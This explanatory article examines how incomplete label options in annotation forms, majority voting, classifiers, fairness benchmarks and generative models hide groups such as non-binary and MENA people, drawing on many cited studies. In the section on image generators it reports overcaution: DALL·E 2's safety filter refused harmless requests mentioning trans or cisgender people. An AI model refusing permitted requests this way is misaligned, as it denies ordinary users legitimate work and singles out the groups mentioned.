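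To deal with unstable estimates for small groups, Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results with a measure of their uncertainty, as the Fair-Speech researchers did for ethnicity. Analysts can also use partial pooling, in which a model moves a small group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further the less data the group has. This prevents extreme estimates based on a handful of people. It can also make a real disadvantage look smaller than it is, so the unadjusted figure should stay available to anyone checking for harm.

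The dataset's documentation should list any removals and mergers, with the rule behind each. An entry could be as short as "Hmong: fewer than 50 speakers, merged into 'other'", which avoids giving an exact count that might expose someone. Fair-Speech did at least mention its missing speakers in one sentence of the paper. Without it, Sheppard and colleagues would have had little reason to think that any non-binary people had taken part.

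## Writing annotation rules and choosing annotators

The non-binary speakers whom Meta left out of Fair-Speech had described their own gender. For many other datasets, annotators label strangers' faces, voices or posts without asking them, using a list someone else wrote. If the list doesn't fit a person, the annotator may be the only one who notices, and the task's rules determine whether the annotator can report it.

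### What an annotator can answer

In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied 210 instruction documents for data work that companies had outsourced to Venezuela and Argentina, and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. In one task, workers had to choose one race for each face from "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". They could use "Ambiguous" only if they couldn't identify the person's race, so a worker who took a man to be Arab would have had no label for him.

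Another task offered "Male", "Female" and "Other", but its instructions defined "Other" as a box with no face in it, which left no label for people outside the first two categories. A later user who saw only the labels could mistake the empty boxes for non-binary people.

Annotators can have several reasons for rejecting the listed labels, and a single leftover option mixes them together:

| What the annotator thinks | Option that records it | What happens without it |
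|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell from this photo" | Unsure | A guess looks like a confident answer |
| "I can tell, but my answer isn't listed" | None of these | The person gets the nearest label |
| "There is nobody here to label" | Not applicable | Empty images get a person's label |

Requiring annotators to choose a label can be useful because those paid by the task may click "unsure" to save effort. Guesses that are right slightly more often than wrong also become useful when a project combines many of them, but only if the right answer is among the options.

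Clients sometimes add missing labels. One set of instructions for labelling street scenes covered pedestrians who were walking or sitting, and the client later added a label for people lying on benches or on the ground. However, workers on the platforms that Miceli and Posada studied could not send feedback to clients, and many instructions threatened to ban them for inaccurate answers. The Venezuelan workers earned about $20 a week on average, while the national minimum wage was around $1 a month. Workers banned before reaching the minimum payout also lost the money they had already earned. Few workers facing these losses will object to the race categories in their instructions.

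Silence from annotators is poor evidence that a list of labels works. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes a Bulgarian firm whose client wanted faces labelled as male or female and as one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. About 98% of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, so most would have struggled to find an accurate label for their own faces. Yet the annotator who managed the project said nobody had asked him about it, and told the researchers, "Everything is clear!" An intern at the firm thought language barriers made such categories hard to discuss. The researchers visited only two companies, both of which deliberately hired people from poor or vulnerable groups, so the case can't show how common such silence is.

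### One screen or two

The arrangement of questions on a screen can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested this in late 2022 with 917 annotators in the United States and 3,000 tweets. Each annotator read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, then labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts. Every tweet received three annotations in each layout.

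| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels and "neither" on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: every tweet for hate speech, then every tweet again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: the same as D in reverse order | 31.8% | 59.0% |

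Annotators using layout D found a quarter more hate speech in the same tweets than those using layout A. Layout A let people tick both labels, but some may have stopped thinking after the first tick. Kern and colleagues suspect that layout A is the most common because it needs the fewest clicks. Tiredness may explain why annotators using layouts D and E found less of whatever they looked for second.

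The researchers then trained copies of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. They scored the copies by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of offensive tweets a model flags and the share of other tweets it does not flag. For offensive language, the models trained on layout A scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%, and layout A's was not the lowest. Models did no better on test labels from their own layout than on those from the others.

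These differences are modest, but models with similar scores can still label individual tweets differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models trained on layouts B to E agreed with one another about offensive language at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the layout A model at only 0.68 to 0.75. Newer models may give different results, though this wouldn't change what the human annotators did. There is no independent standard for hate speech that could show which layout produced the right labels. A dataset's documentation should therefore include the screens annotators saw as well as the definitions.

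### Asking about each category separately

Asking about each label separately also lets annotators reject all of them without looking for a "none of the above" option. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 annotators images of digits and asked about each digit from 0 to 9 in turn, with the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". They chose this format because survey research suggests that people who can tick everything that applies often settle for the first plausible option. The same research suggests that an "unsure" button doesn't make people put in less effort.

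The researchers turned the answers into soft labels, which divide an image between several categories instead of naming one winner. In one version, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5:

> annotator's share for a label = weight given to that label ÷ total weight given to all labels

If an annotator answers "yes" to 4, "unsure" to 9 and "no" to the rest, 4 gets 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, and 9 gets 33%. The soft label is the average of these shares across annotators, about six per image. If an annotator answers "no" to all ten digits, the image goes into a separate "not a digit" class.

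Annotators agreed completely on 60% of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and their majority answer differed from the original label on about 3%. For a second collection, of deliberately ambiguous digits that software generated and labelled, they agreed completely on only 19%, and their majority answer differed from the label on about a third. The images the software generated as ambiguous digits often didn't match what the annotators considered ambiguous.

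To test whether the disagreement itself was useful, Pavlovic and colleagues trained models on soft labels and on the majority answers from the same annotators. On the MNIST images that people had disagreed about, one small network scored 73.7% with soft labels and 69.8% with majority answers. The researchers consider the improvement in calibration more important. With soft labels, the models' confidence came closer to the spread of human opinion, especially on difficult images.

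A digit usually has a right answer that its writer could confirm, and everybody knows that there are only ten, so the results don't transfer directly to identity. The format might still help. Suppose the voice company buys an archive of old radio programmes and can't ask the speakers anything. It could ask annotators two questions:

> Does this voice sound like a woman's? Yes / No / Unsure
>
> Does this voice sound like a man's? Yes / No / Unsure

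When annotators judge "woman" and "man" separately, two "no" answers mean that neither label fits the voice, whereas two "unsure" answers suggest that the recording gives too little to go on. A single choice between "woman" and "man" would hide both outcomes. Two "no" answers wouldn't show that the speaker was non-binary, because the labels still record how annotators perceive the voice, as they do with faces. Asking about each label separately also gets slow with long lists. For 30 ethnic groups, a project would probably have to ask about a few likely ones and add "none of these".

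### Whose idea of identity ends up in the labels

Annotators have to interpret even well-designed options. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker interviewed and observed freelance and outsourced workers for *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025). Clients often expected the workers to be fast and objective, but they applied their own perspectives on identity when collecting and labelling images. The researchers link some of the resulting biases to client instructions that did not account for those perspectives.

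The client's interpretation can be worse than the annotator's. Many of the Latin American workers whom Miceli and Posada interviewed found the race list meaningless because it followed US ideas of race. One worker, Gonzalo, said that a sentence such as "kick the latinos out" would not count as hateful under the rules he had to follow, although a Latino reader would see it differently. If he disagreed, the client would mark his work as wrong. In another task, clients told workers not to count an image as "racist", although the researchers considered it clearly antisemitic.

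The best-known evidence of bias in annotation concerns African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, spoken by many Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that annotators for several widely used datasets tended to rate tweets with features of this dialect as more toxic. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. The paper also found that telling annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in made them significantly less likely to call it offensive, so adding a sentence of context to the instructions might remove some of the bias.

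Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber's *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found the same pattern in all five datasets it tested. Swearing accounts for some of the gap but apparently not all of it. Among tweets containing the same insult for women, one classifier was 2.7 times more likely to label those in African American English as hate speech, but among tweets containing a reclaimed racial term, it was slightly less likely to do so.

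Later work found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Hostility doesn't explain all such ratings, however. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators overall rated tweets in the dialect as less offensive than vulgar tweets, and far less offensive than anti-Black ones. But white annotators and liberal annotators rated tweets in the dialect as slightly more racist than vulgar tweets, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, while Black annotators and conservative annotators did not rate the two significantly differently. Well-meaning annotators who don't know the dialect may mistake a word that its speakers consider ordinary for a slur.

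Replacing people with software doesn't avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) describes an experiment in which 19 models labelled pairs of texts with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Having a person check the software's labels isn't enough either. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that people who check a machine's suggestion tend to accept it if it looks plausible.

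### When five annotators vote

Projects often pay several annotators to label each item and keep the most common answer. Suppose 10% of the annotators belong to a group that a set of posts might insult, and the project picks five annotators at random for each post. The chance that exactly k of the five belong to the group is

> P(k) = C(5, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(5 − k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from five.

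| Group members among the five | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% |
| Two | 7.3% |
| Three or more | 0.9% |

The group has a majority on fewer than one post in a hundred, and on most posts it has no vote. Employing more annotators per post makes a majority rarer. With eleven annotators, the group would have a majority on about 0.03% of posts.

The same arithmetic is why people use majority voting. If a question has a factual answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five will be wrong only 0.9% of the time. Voting removes a consistent minority judgement as efficiently as it removes careless mistakes, because a vote count doesn't show why an annotator disagreed.

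Group members can influence a panel's label without being a majority of the panel. Suppose they make up 10% of a project's annotators and all find a certain kind of post insulting, as do 30% of the other annotators. If each label is decided by majority vote, randomly chosen panels of five would label 27% of such posts insulting, compared with 16% if the project employed no group members. A panel made up entirely of group members would label all of them insulting.

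Quality checks can make this worse. Many projects measure quality by agreement between annotators, and Munir and colleagues point out in their review that the easiest way to raise agreement is to remove whoever disagrees. A project that drops annotators who often vote against the majority will tend to drop members of the group.

### Alternatives to a majority vote

| Approach | What it can save | Where it fails |
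|---|---|---|
| Keep every annotator's label | Disagreement that a vote would discard | Posts that no group member saw |
| Recruit from the affected group | Knowledge of the group's language and experience | Disagreement within the group, if the project treats it as one voice |
| Weight by expertise | A well-informed answer among several poor ones | Cases where the project rewards the wrong kind of expertise |

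Keeping every label costs almost nothing, because the project has already paid for them. It also lets later users try different rules. In jury learning, a method the review describes, the developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury and a model predicts how it would vote. Changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether something was toxic. But in the example above, nobody from the group labelled 59% of the posts, and no method of analysis can recover the group's opinions of those posts.

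Deliberate recruitment fills that gap, but its effects vary by group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from annotators inside and outside the group that each text targets. Outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asian annotators did. Recruiting from the affected group could therefore restore harmless posts that outsiders would have flagged and catch insults they would have missed.

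Some researchers go further and use only labels from members of the group. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion in African American English, collected annotations for 875 tweets and took its reference labels only from community members. These annotators generally saw more emotion in the tweets than outsiders did, though outsiders more often saw disgust in tweets with many features of the dialect. Relying on community labels gives speakers authority over what their dialect means, which seems reasonable for a question about language.

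Community members don't all agree, though. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) examines slurs that some members of a targeted group have reclaimed, and argues that comparing a group's average with everyone else's assumes a shared view that may not exist. One gay annotator might use a word affectionately while another remembers hearing it during a beating. A project that employs one person to represent a community repeats the majority-vote problem within that group. Annotators recruited this way are also paid to read insults aimed at them, and a fair project would let them stop without losing money.

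Weighting by expertise requires someone to decide who the experts are. One of the datasets in the study by Davidson and colleagues had expert labels, yet the classifier trained on it flagged tweets in African American English as sexist at almost twice the rate of other tweets. The review by Munir and colleagues cites research in which academic and clinical experts overestimated how well people with intellectual disabilities would understand simplified texts. In other work it cites, people with direct experience of a subject labelled specialised data more accurately than paid crowdworkers. These findings suggest that lived experience should count as expertise, but they don't establish how much extra weight it should get. If four annotators outvote one group member, the member's vote must count more than four times as much as each of theirs to change the result, and at that weight one careless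 click by the member can also decide the label.

It is probably safest to reserve annotator places for group members on posts about their group, keep every label, and show how members and non-members voted. If two of the five places were reserved, members could still be outvoted every time, but anyone opening the file would see that they had disagreed.

### The annotators' own forms

All of these methods except simple vote-keeping require the project to know who its annotators are, so it has to ask them about their identities, which projects often don't do. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) notes that clients tend to choose crowdworkers by measures of quality and seldom document their social position. When a project does ask, its form, like any other, can lack an option for some people's identities.

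In *Activating the Annotator*, a study of annotators' lived experience, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 104 people through Prolific to label posts about immigration, religion or gender. For immigration and religion, the recruitment settings allowed only "male" or "female" as a person's sex. The published summary lists 56 men and 48 women, so readers can't tell from it whether non-binary annotators read the immigration posts differently. The summary also puts seven people in a "Mixed / undisclosed" category, which combines those with several ethnic backgrounds and those who didn't give one.

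The recruitment categories were also imprecise. The researchers wanted half of the participants to have direct experience of the subject and half to lack it. For the posts about gender, a heterosexual woman and a non-binary person both counted as having relevant experience, and only heterosexual men counted as lacking it. Of the 52 people recruited as lacking such experience of their subject, seven later said they had it. Five of the seven were among the 12 recruited for the religion posts.

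A project therefore can't search for annotators whose group isn't listed in the platform's profile questions. It can add its own background question, with the same write-in line and "prefer not to say" option that it would offer anyone else. It makes sense to ask this after the labelling, so that the question doesn't influence the labels. The benefit of asking is lost if an analyst later removes the rare groups, as happened to the three Middle Eastern annotators in the study of sexist tweets.

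### The case against sorting annotators by background

A more basic objection is that an annotator's background does little to predict how they will label a particular item. In the study of sexist tweets, demographic features accounted for only about 8% of the variation in labels. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed cite Fleisig and colleagues, who noted in 2024 that demographic attributes predict individual annotators' behaviour poorly, and Orlikowski and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a person's own earlier judgements were a far better guide.

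This is a good reason not to guess what a Black or gay annotator "would have said", or to ask a language model to play one. But the make-up of the pool can still matter. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other find a certain post offensive. Guessing an annotator's answer from their group would be right 60% of the time, and group would account for only 4% of the variation in answers. But if panels of five decided by majority vote, a panel from the first group would label the post offensive 68% of the time, and a panel from the second 32%. Small differences between individuals become large differences between datasets when a project recruits mostly from one group and takes a vote.

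The lived-experience study offers another possible reason for the weak predictions: people may not think about their own lives while they label. Sixty of the 104 participants first read a short scene, such as a town meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked them up to five questions about their experiences, and software turned the conversation into a first-person account that they could reread while labelling. The other 44 went straight to labelling. Everyone rated ten deliberately ambiguous posts for harm on a five-point scale, which produced 1,040 annotations.

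Recruiting people with direct experience made no significant difference to the harm ratings, which supports the objection. But the conversation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12, and in a sample of the written explanations, the share that drew on the annotator's own position or knowledge rose from 21% to 51%. Participants also disagreed more after the conversation, which the researchers take as a sign that it hadn't simply pushed everyone towards one answer. However, agreement rose slightly in the immigration group, which included more than half of the participants.

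The researchers describe the study as preliminary. They wrote the 30 posts to divide readers, so the effects would probably be smaller on ordinary data. Participants who had the conversation also knew that the study concerned lived experience, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Of 12 model-written accounts that the researchers checked against the conversations, five contained something that the participant's words didn't support, so an annotator could end up relying on a partly invented version of their own life.

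In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) let annotators name the relevant parts of their identity. Thirty crowdworkers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, highlighted the passages that influenced them, and linked each passage to aspects of their identity. They could choose from a list of 11 aspects, including class, religion and native language, or add their own. One non-binary participant added "feminist" and "assigned sex at birth". A Black woman selected gender for the job advertisement and ethnicity for the skincare one, a change that a single background form could not have captured.

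A longer list of categories didn't always produce a better match. One woman objected that the skincare advertisement excluded people on low incomes, but tagged her comment "gender" even though the list included class. The tag partly fit, because she had also mentioned beauty standards for women, but the researchers suspect that people sometimes fall back on familiar categories. Some participants found it upsetting to recall discrimination, and others wrote only a word or two, perhaps because they didn't want to share more.

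The study had no comparison group, only five participants agreed to a follow-up interview, and the researchers excluded two people who had answered in Spanish. It can't show whether this kind of reflection produces better labels. Participants also took an average of 32 minutes on two short texts, far too slow for labelling a whole dataset. But a project could try it with a few dozen annotators before the main work begins, while there is still time to add any labels they find missing.

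## Following a missing label into the trained model

A trained model can't supply a label that nobody added before training. Suppose the voice company keeps its two-option form and trains a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, to guess each speaker's gender. People object strongly to using gender labels this way, but it is the simplest case for showing what happens to the missing group.

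### Why a classifier cannot give the missing answer

A typical classifier reaches its answer in four steps:

1. Before training, the software reads the gender column, finds two different values and gives the model two outputs, "female" and "male".
2. For each recording, the model calculates a score for each output. A score can be any number, positive or negative.
3. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
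4. During training, the software compares the probabilities with the recorded label and adjusts the model to make that label more probable next time.

With two outputs, the formula is

> P(female) = e^(female score) ÷ (e^(female score) + e^(male score))

where e is a constant, about 2.718. "Non-binary" has no output and therefore no score, so no amount of training can make it the answer. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, because the formula divides each part by the total. Scores of 1.2 for "female" and 0.8 for "male" give 60% and 40%. Scores of −3.0 and −3.4 give exactly the same result, because only the difference between them matters. So a voice with low scores for both labels can look just like a voice with high scores for both.

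Training also treats the form's wrong labels as correct. Suppose 100 non-binary volunteers have similar voices, and 60 ticked "female" and 40 "male". A well-trained model will give a voice like theirs about a 60% probability of "female". This is a reasonable prediction of which box the speaker would tick on that form, but it doesn't measure the chance that the speaker is a woman.

The company could make the classifier decline to answer whenever neither probability reaches 90%. That would hold back some wrong labels, but it would also reject women and men with poor microphones and miss any non-binary speaker whose voice gets 99% for "female". Another design calculates a separate probability for each label, so that both can be low, like the two yes-or-no questions for annotators in the radio archive. But if every training example came from the two-option form, the model has had no examples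 in which both labels were marked wrong.

### A test that counts wrong answers as right

Companies usually test a classifier on examples that they kept out of training. If those examples come from the same form, they have the same gap. Suppose the test set has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are non-binary, and the form offers two genders. The model matches the recorded label for 970 of the other 980 people and for 18 of the 20. If the 980 all agree with their own labels, the results are:

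| Compared with | People | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | All 1,000 | 988 | 98.8% |
| Self-description | All 1,000 | 970 | 97.0% |
| Self-description | The 980 women and men | 970 | 99.0% |
| Self-description | The 20 non-binary people | 0 | 0% |

The company sees only the first row. Its test counts 18 wrong answers as correct, and counts the other two as mistakes only because the model's wrong answer differs from the wrong answer on file. Nobody can work out the last row from the data, because nothing in it identifies the 20 people. A test set of a million people from the same form would have the same problem.

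An improvement can even lower the score on such a test. Suppose the company lets people correct their labels, and 12 of the 20 change theirs to "non-binary". The labels are now right for 982 people, or 98.2%. But if the old labels of 11 of those 12 people matched the test file, the recorded accuracy drops from 98.8% to 97.7%. Anyone choosing between the two versions by test score would pick the worse one.

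Fairness checks often leave out the same groups. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, observes that fairness research generally reduces race to Black and White and gender to men and women. If the classifier above is equally accurate for women and men, such a check finds no gender gap, even though the classifier gets every non-binary person wrong. Wang also warns against treating all missing groups alike. Multiracial people may fit with another racial group or stand alone, but non-binary people, by definition, should not be merged into another gender.

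Most AI systems don't predict gender, however. A speech recogniser, for example, learns from recordings and transcripts, and a missing gender option doesn't change the transcripts. The missing option affects what developers can measure, and so perhaps what they fix. It affects the model directly only if developers also use the gender labels in training, for instance to balance the number of recordings from each group.

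### How a listed group absorbs a hidden one

When the company does use gender labels to compare error rates, the non-binary speakers whom the form recorded as "female" become part of the result for women. If these hidden speakers make up a share w of the recorded group, and everyone speaks the same number of words, then

> observed rate = (1 − w) × rate of the listed group + w × rate of the hidden group

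Suppose the recogniser gets 10% of women's words wrong and 20% of the hidden speakers' words, and the hidden speakers are 1% of the recorded group. The observed error rate is 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 20%, or 10.1%, so the ten-point gap raises the group's total by only 0.1 points.

Nobody could detect the hidden group from the 10.1% figure. It would be the same if there were no hidden speakers and women's true error rate was 10.1%, or if hidden speakers made up 0.5% of the group and the recogniser got 30% of their words wrong.

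A missing option distorts results for the listed group more when that group is small. In the New Jersey experiment described earlier, 6.6% of women were "gay or lesbian" on the short list of options and 2.1% on the long one. Taken at face value, this means about two-thirds of the women in the short-list category would have chosen something else if they could. If the error rates are again 10% for the listed group and 20% for the unlisted one, the observed rate for "gay or lesbian" women would be 16.8%, mostly because of errors on women who would have chosen another label. The experiment's numbers were too small for the two-thirds estimate to be reliable, but a much lower share would still distort the result.

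### Cognitive difficulty among Middle Eastern and North African adults

American health data include an example of a group absorbed in this way. In the years studied, the American Community Survey had no box for Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) people, but it did ask about ancestry and place of birth. Kindratt and Tnesh (2024), in *Health Equity Approach to Examine Cognitive Difficulty*, used those answers to look for MENA adults among almost 7.3 million people aged 45 and over. They found 67,213, of whom 60,993 (91%) were recorded as White, 3,699 as "some other race" and 1,957 as Black.

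The researchers then took the MENA adults out and compared the remaining groups again. Black adults' odds of reporting cognitive difficulty went from 1.23 times those of White adults to 1.24 times. Someone checking only whether the White category was a good enough baseline would have found almost nothing wrong with it.

The result for MENA adults was very different. In *Will cognitive health disparity estimates change in 2030?*, Tnesh and Kindratt (2025) studied 3.35 million people aged 65 and over and gave MENA adults their own category. MENA adults had 1.53 times the odds of cognitive difficulty that White adults had (plausible range 1.43 to 1.62). The other comparisons again barely changed, and the figure for Black adults went from 1.38 to 1.39.

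The absorption formula shows how both results can be true. Suppose 10% of White older adults report cognitive difficulty and MENA adults make up 1% of the people recorded as White. With odds 1.53 times as high, MENA adults would have a rate of about 14.5%. Counting them as White raises the White rate from 10% to 10.05%, about enough to lower a ratio of 1.39 to 1.38.

A single MENA category also hides differences. Kindratt and Smith (2025), in *Capturing cognitive health disparities on the national and state level*, found that, nationally and in California, MENA adults aged 45 and over had higher odds of cognitive difficulty than Black adults after adjusting for social and demographic differences. They had lower odds than Black adults in New York and Michigan, so a national figure would be a poor guide for a clinic in either state.

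These studies isolate the effect of the categories unusually well, because the people and their health answers stay the same and only the grouping changes. They are limited as evidence about health, since the survey asks yes-or-no questions about difficulties and doesn't collect diagnoses. Some people with MENA ancestry also might not tick a MENA box. No one trained a model on the data, but a developer who built a risk model using the survey's race column would start most MENA adults from the White average, and would need data on birthplace or ancestry to discover the error. Tnesh and Kindratt say it is critical that the survey include a MENA box from 2027, but the Census Bureau has since said that it will use the 1997 categories that year.

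### Speech recognition for people labelled "other"

The best-known result for speech comes from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings that volunteers donate to the software organisation Mozilla. In version 16, speakers could label themselves "male", "female" or "other" (Mozilla has since added more specific options). Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, used the recordings to test two widely used speech recognisers, OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T. They measured the gap as

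> gap = 100 × (error rate for "other" − error rate for "male") ÷ error rate for "male"

so a gap of 37% means that if a model got 10% of men's words wrong, it got 13.7% wrong for speakers labelled "other".

| Model | Catalan | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 4.7% | 37.2% | 0.0% | −2.0% | 5.2% |
| SeamlessM4T | 52.8% | 17.2% | 38.7% | 11.4% | −0.5% |

The models did worse for "other" speakers in seven of the ten comparisons, and some of the gaps are large. But the biggest gap, for Catalan, comes from eight recordings, and the largest sample, for Spanish, had only 86. Attanasio and colleagues estimated each error rate by drawing 40% of the smaller group at random, 1,000 times. For Catalan, that means about three recordings per draw. Repeating the draw makes the average for those eight recordings very precise, but it adds no new speakers, so the statistical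 significance the paper reports is weak evidence here. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

Sheppard and colleagues overstate the result, describing a significant drop in performance for "other" speakers in every model, based on 8 to 86 speakers per language. In the original paper, those numbers are counts of recordings, and one person can donate several. The paper also reports no gap for Whisper in English and slightly better results for "other" speakers in two comparisons.

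A few people with strong accents or bad microphones could account for a gap in samples this small. Even a much larger sample would not show that a short list of genders caused the errors, because neither company has released its training data and nobody outside can check how many non-binary speakers it included. The causes of such gaps are unclear even where data are plentiful. Attanasio and colleagues compared women and men across 19 languages and found that the gap favoured women in some languages and men in others, and that differences in pitch, speaking rate and vocabulary didn't explain it.

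The study does show the value of having a third option in the test data. The researchers could not have made the comparison with Fleurs, another of their datasets, because it labels speakers only "male" or "female". They acknowledge that "other" still puts people with quite different genders into one group.

### Labelled identities that the score left out

A dataset can include a label for a group, and somebody calculating a score from it can still leave that group out. Researchers use Civil Comments, an archive of online comments, to train and test software that detects toxic language. Raters judged the toxicity of 1.8 million comments and, for 450,000 of them, ticked which identities the comment mentioned (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). These identity labels describe the people a comment is about,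 and its writer may not share their identity.

The published data have 24 identity labels. Jigsaw, the Google company behind the project, used them in a public competition to build less biased toxicity models. According to *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a course page that reproduces the competition's description, only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set counted towards the evaluation. *MAFIA* (2024), a later paper on reducing bias in language models, lists the nine that qualified:

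| Kind of identity | Counted in the score | Labelled but left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female | Transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | Gay or lesbian | Heterosexual, bisexual, other |
| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim | Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, White | Asian, Latino, other |
| Disability | Psychiatric disability or mental illness | Physical, intellectual or learning, other |

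The smallest identity category to qualify, psychiatric disability or mental illness, had 511 examples. Every "other" category had too few examples to qualify, so the fairness part of the score included no separate measure for anyone whose identity was not listed.

That part of the score could detect serious faults in how a model treated the groups it covered. One of its measures is the chance that a toxic comment that doesn't mention the group gets a higher toxicity score than a harmless comment that does. A perfect model scores 1, and a coin toss 0.5. When Borkan and colleagues tried this measure on simple made-up sentences, an early version of Jigsaw's model scored 0.43 for the word "homosexual", which means it tended to rate harmless sentences containing the word as more toxic than toxic sentences without it. Developers then expanded the training data with harmless examples that mentioned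 certain identities, and a later version scored 0.91. On short real comments, the scores that didn't improve were for groups, such as Black and Asian people, for which the developers had added no such examples.

Suppose a competitor's model flagged every harmless comment about transgender people. The fairness part of the score had no measure for this group. Comments about transgender people could affect that part only if they also mentioned one of the nine counted identities, or as part of the much larger pool of other comments with which it compared each of the nine. The competitor would probably lose only a little, on fairness or overall performance, because just 2,499 comments in the dataset are labelled as mentioning transgender people. About 21% of those comments are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so a detector has to tell abuse of this group from ordinary conversation about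 it.

Borkan and colleagues sensibly wanted plenty of examples, because results for small groups are unstable. But their own paper used a lower threshold, reporting results for every identity with more than 100 short comments, which included Asian people, Latinos and atheists. The competition could have published results for the other 15 identities in a separate table, with a warning about their uncertainty, and left them out of the ranking.

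Even the counts depend on the cutoff an analyst chooses. Each label is the fraction of raters who thought a comment mentioned a given identity. For one supportive comment to the "LGBT community", 80% of raters ticked gay or lesbian, 60% bisexual and only 30% transgender, although the T stands for transgender. An analyst who counted an identity only when at least half of the raters chose it would not count this comment as mentioning transgender people.

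The competition's cut-off created a gap only in measurement, because it left the comments and their labels unchanged. It can't show whether the submitted models treated transgender people worse.

### Stories and pictures of non-binary people

Generative models don't choose from a fixed list of genders. A chatbot can write "non-binary", so if non-binary people are missing from its output, there must be another cause.

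In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT for 40 pieces about "a person" in situations such as buying a car or applying for jobs. The main character was "she" in 22 pieces, "he" in 15 and "they" in none, and the other three used no pronouns for the character. This is weak evidence of erasure. If 1% of people are non-binary and ChatGPT wrote about them that often, a set of 40 pieces would still contain no non-binary main characters about two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues' definition would also require a critic to say what a piece about an unspecified person ought to reflect, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

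In the 40 pieces about "a non-binary person", ChatGPT always used "they", but the characters' lives revolved around being non-binary. Their goals often involved advocating for inclusion, and being misgendered came up as a challenge 13 times. One character chose a car whose versatility was "a reflection of their fluid identity". In the matching pieces about men, the usual challenges were unemployment, rejection emails and job applications.

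Gaba and colleagues also interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT's responses, including nine non-binary or transgender participants, who noted condescending and stereotypical portrayals. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this objection is. The cause of the portrayals is also uncertain. Writers may mention that someone is non-binary mostly when gender is the subject, so a model trained on their writing learns to connect the two. In that case the problem is in the source material, and adding an option to a form wouldn't solve it.

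Earlier image generators had similar faults. For *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) had people examine 984 pictures from three of these models. Of the pictures for non-binary terms, 28% contained symbols or text, significantly more than for plain words such as "man" and "woman". Of the pictures for trans terms, 12% showed nudity. A rule applied after training also kept some people out of the pictures. DALL·E 2 refused several requests for a smiling trans or transgender person stroking a dog on a couch, but accepted the same request for a man, a woman or a person. The researchers suspect that its safety filter reacted to "stroking" next to a trans term. DALL·E 2 also refused some requests that used "cisgender", meaning not transgender, so the filter may have been reacting to any explicit mention of gender identity.

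### Experiments that change only the list

To find out how much the options themselves matter, a researcher would have to change them and keep everything else the same. Some models make the first part easy, because a user can supply a new list of options without retraining.

OpenAI's CLIP compares a picture with any set of written labels and picks the closest. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes a test in which the labels included crime-related words and non-human animals. When the researchers added "child" to the list, CLIP put far fewer pictures of people under 20 in those categories. The model and the pictures were the same, so the missing option must have caused many of the offensive labels.

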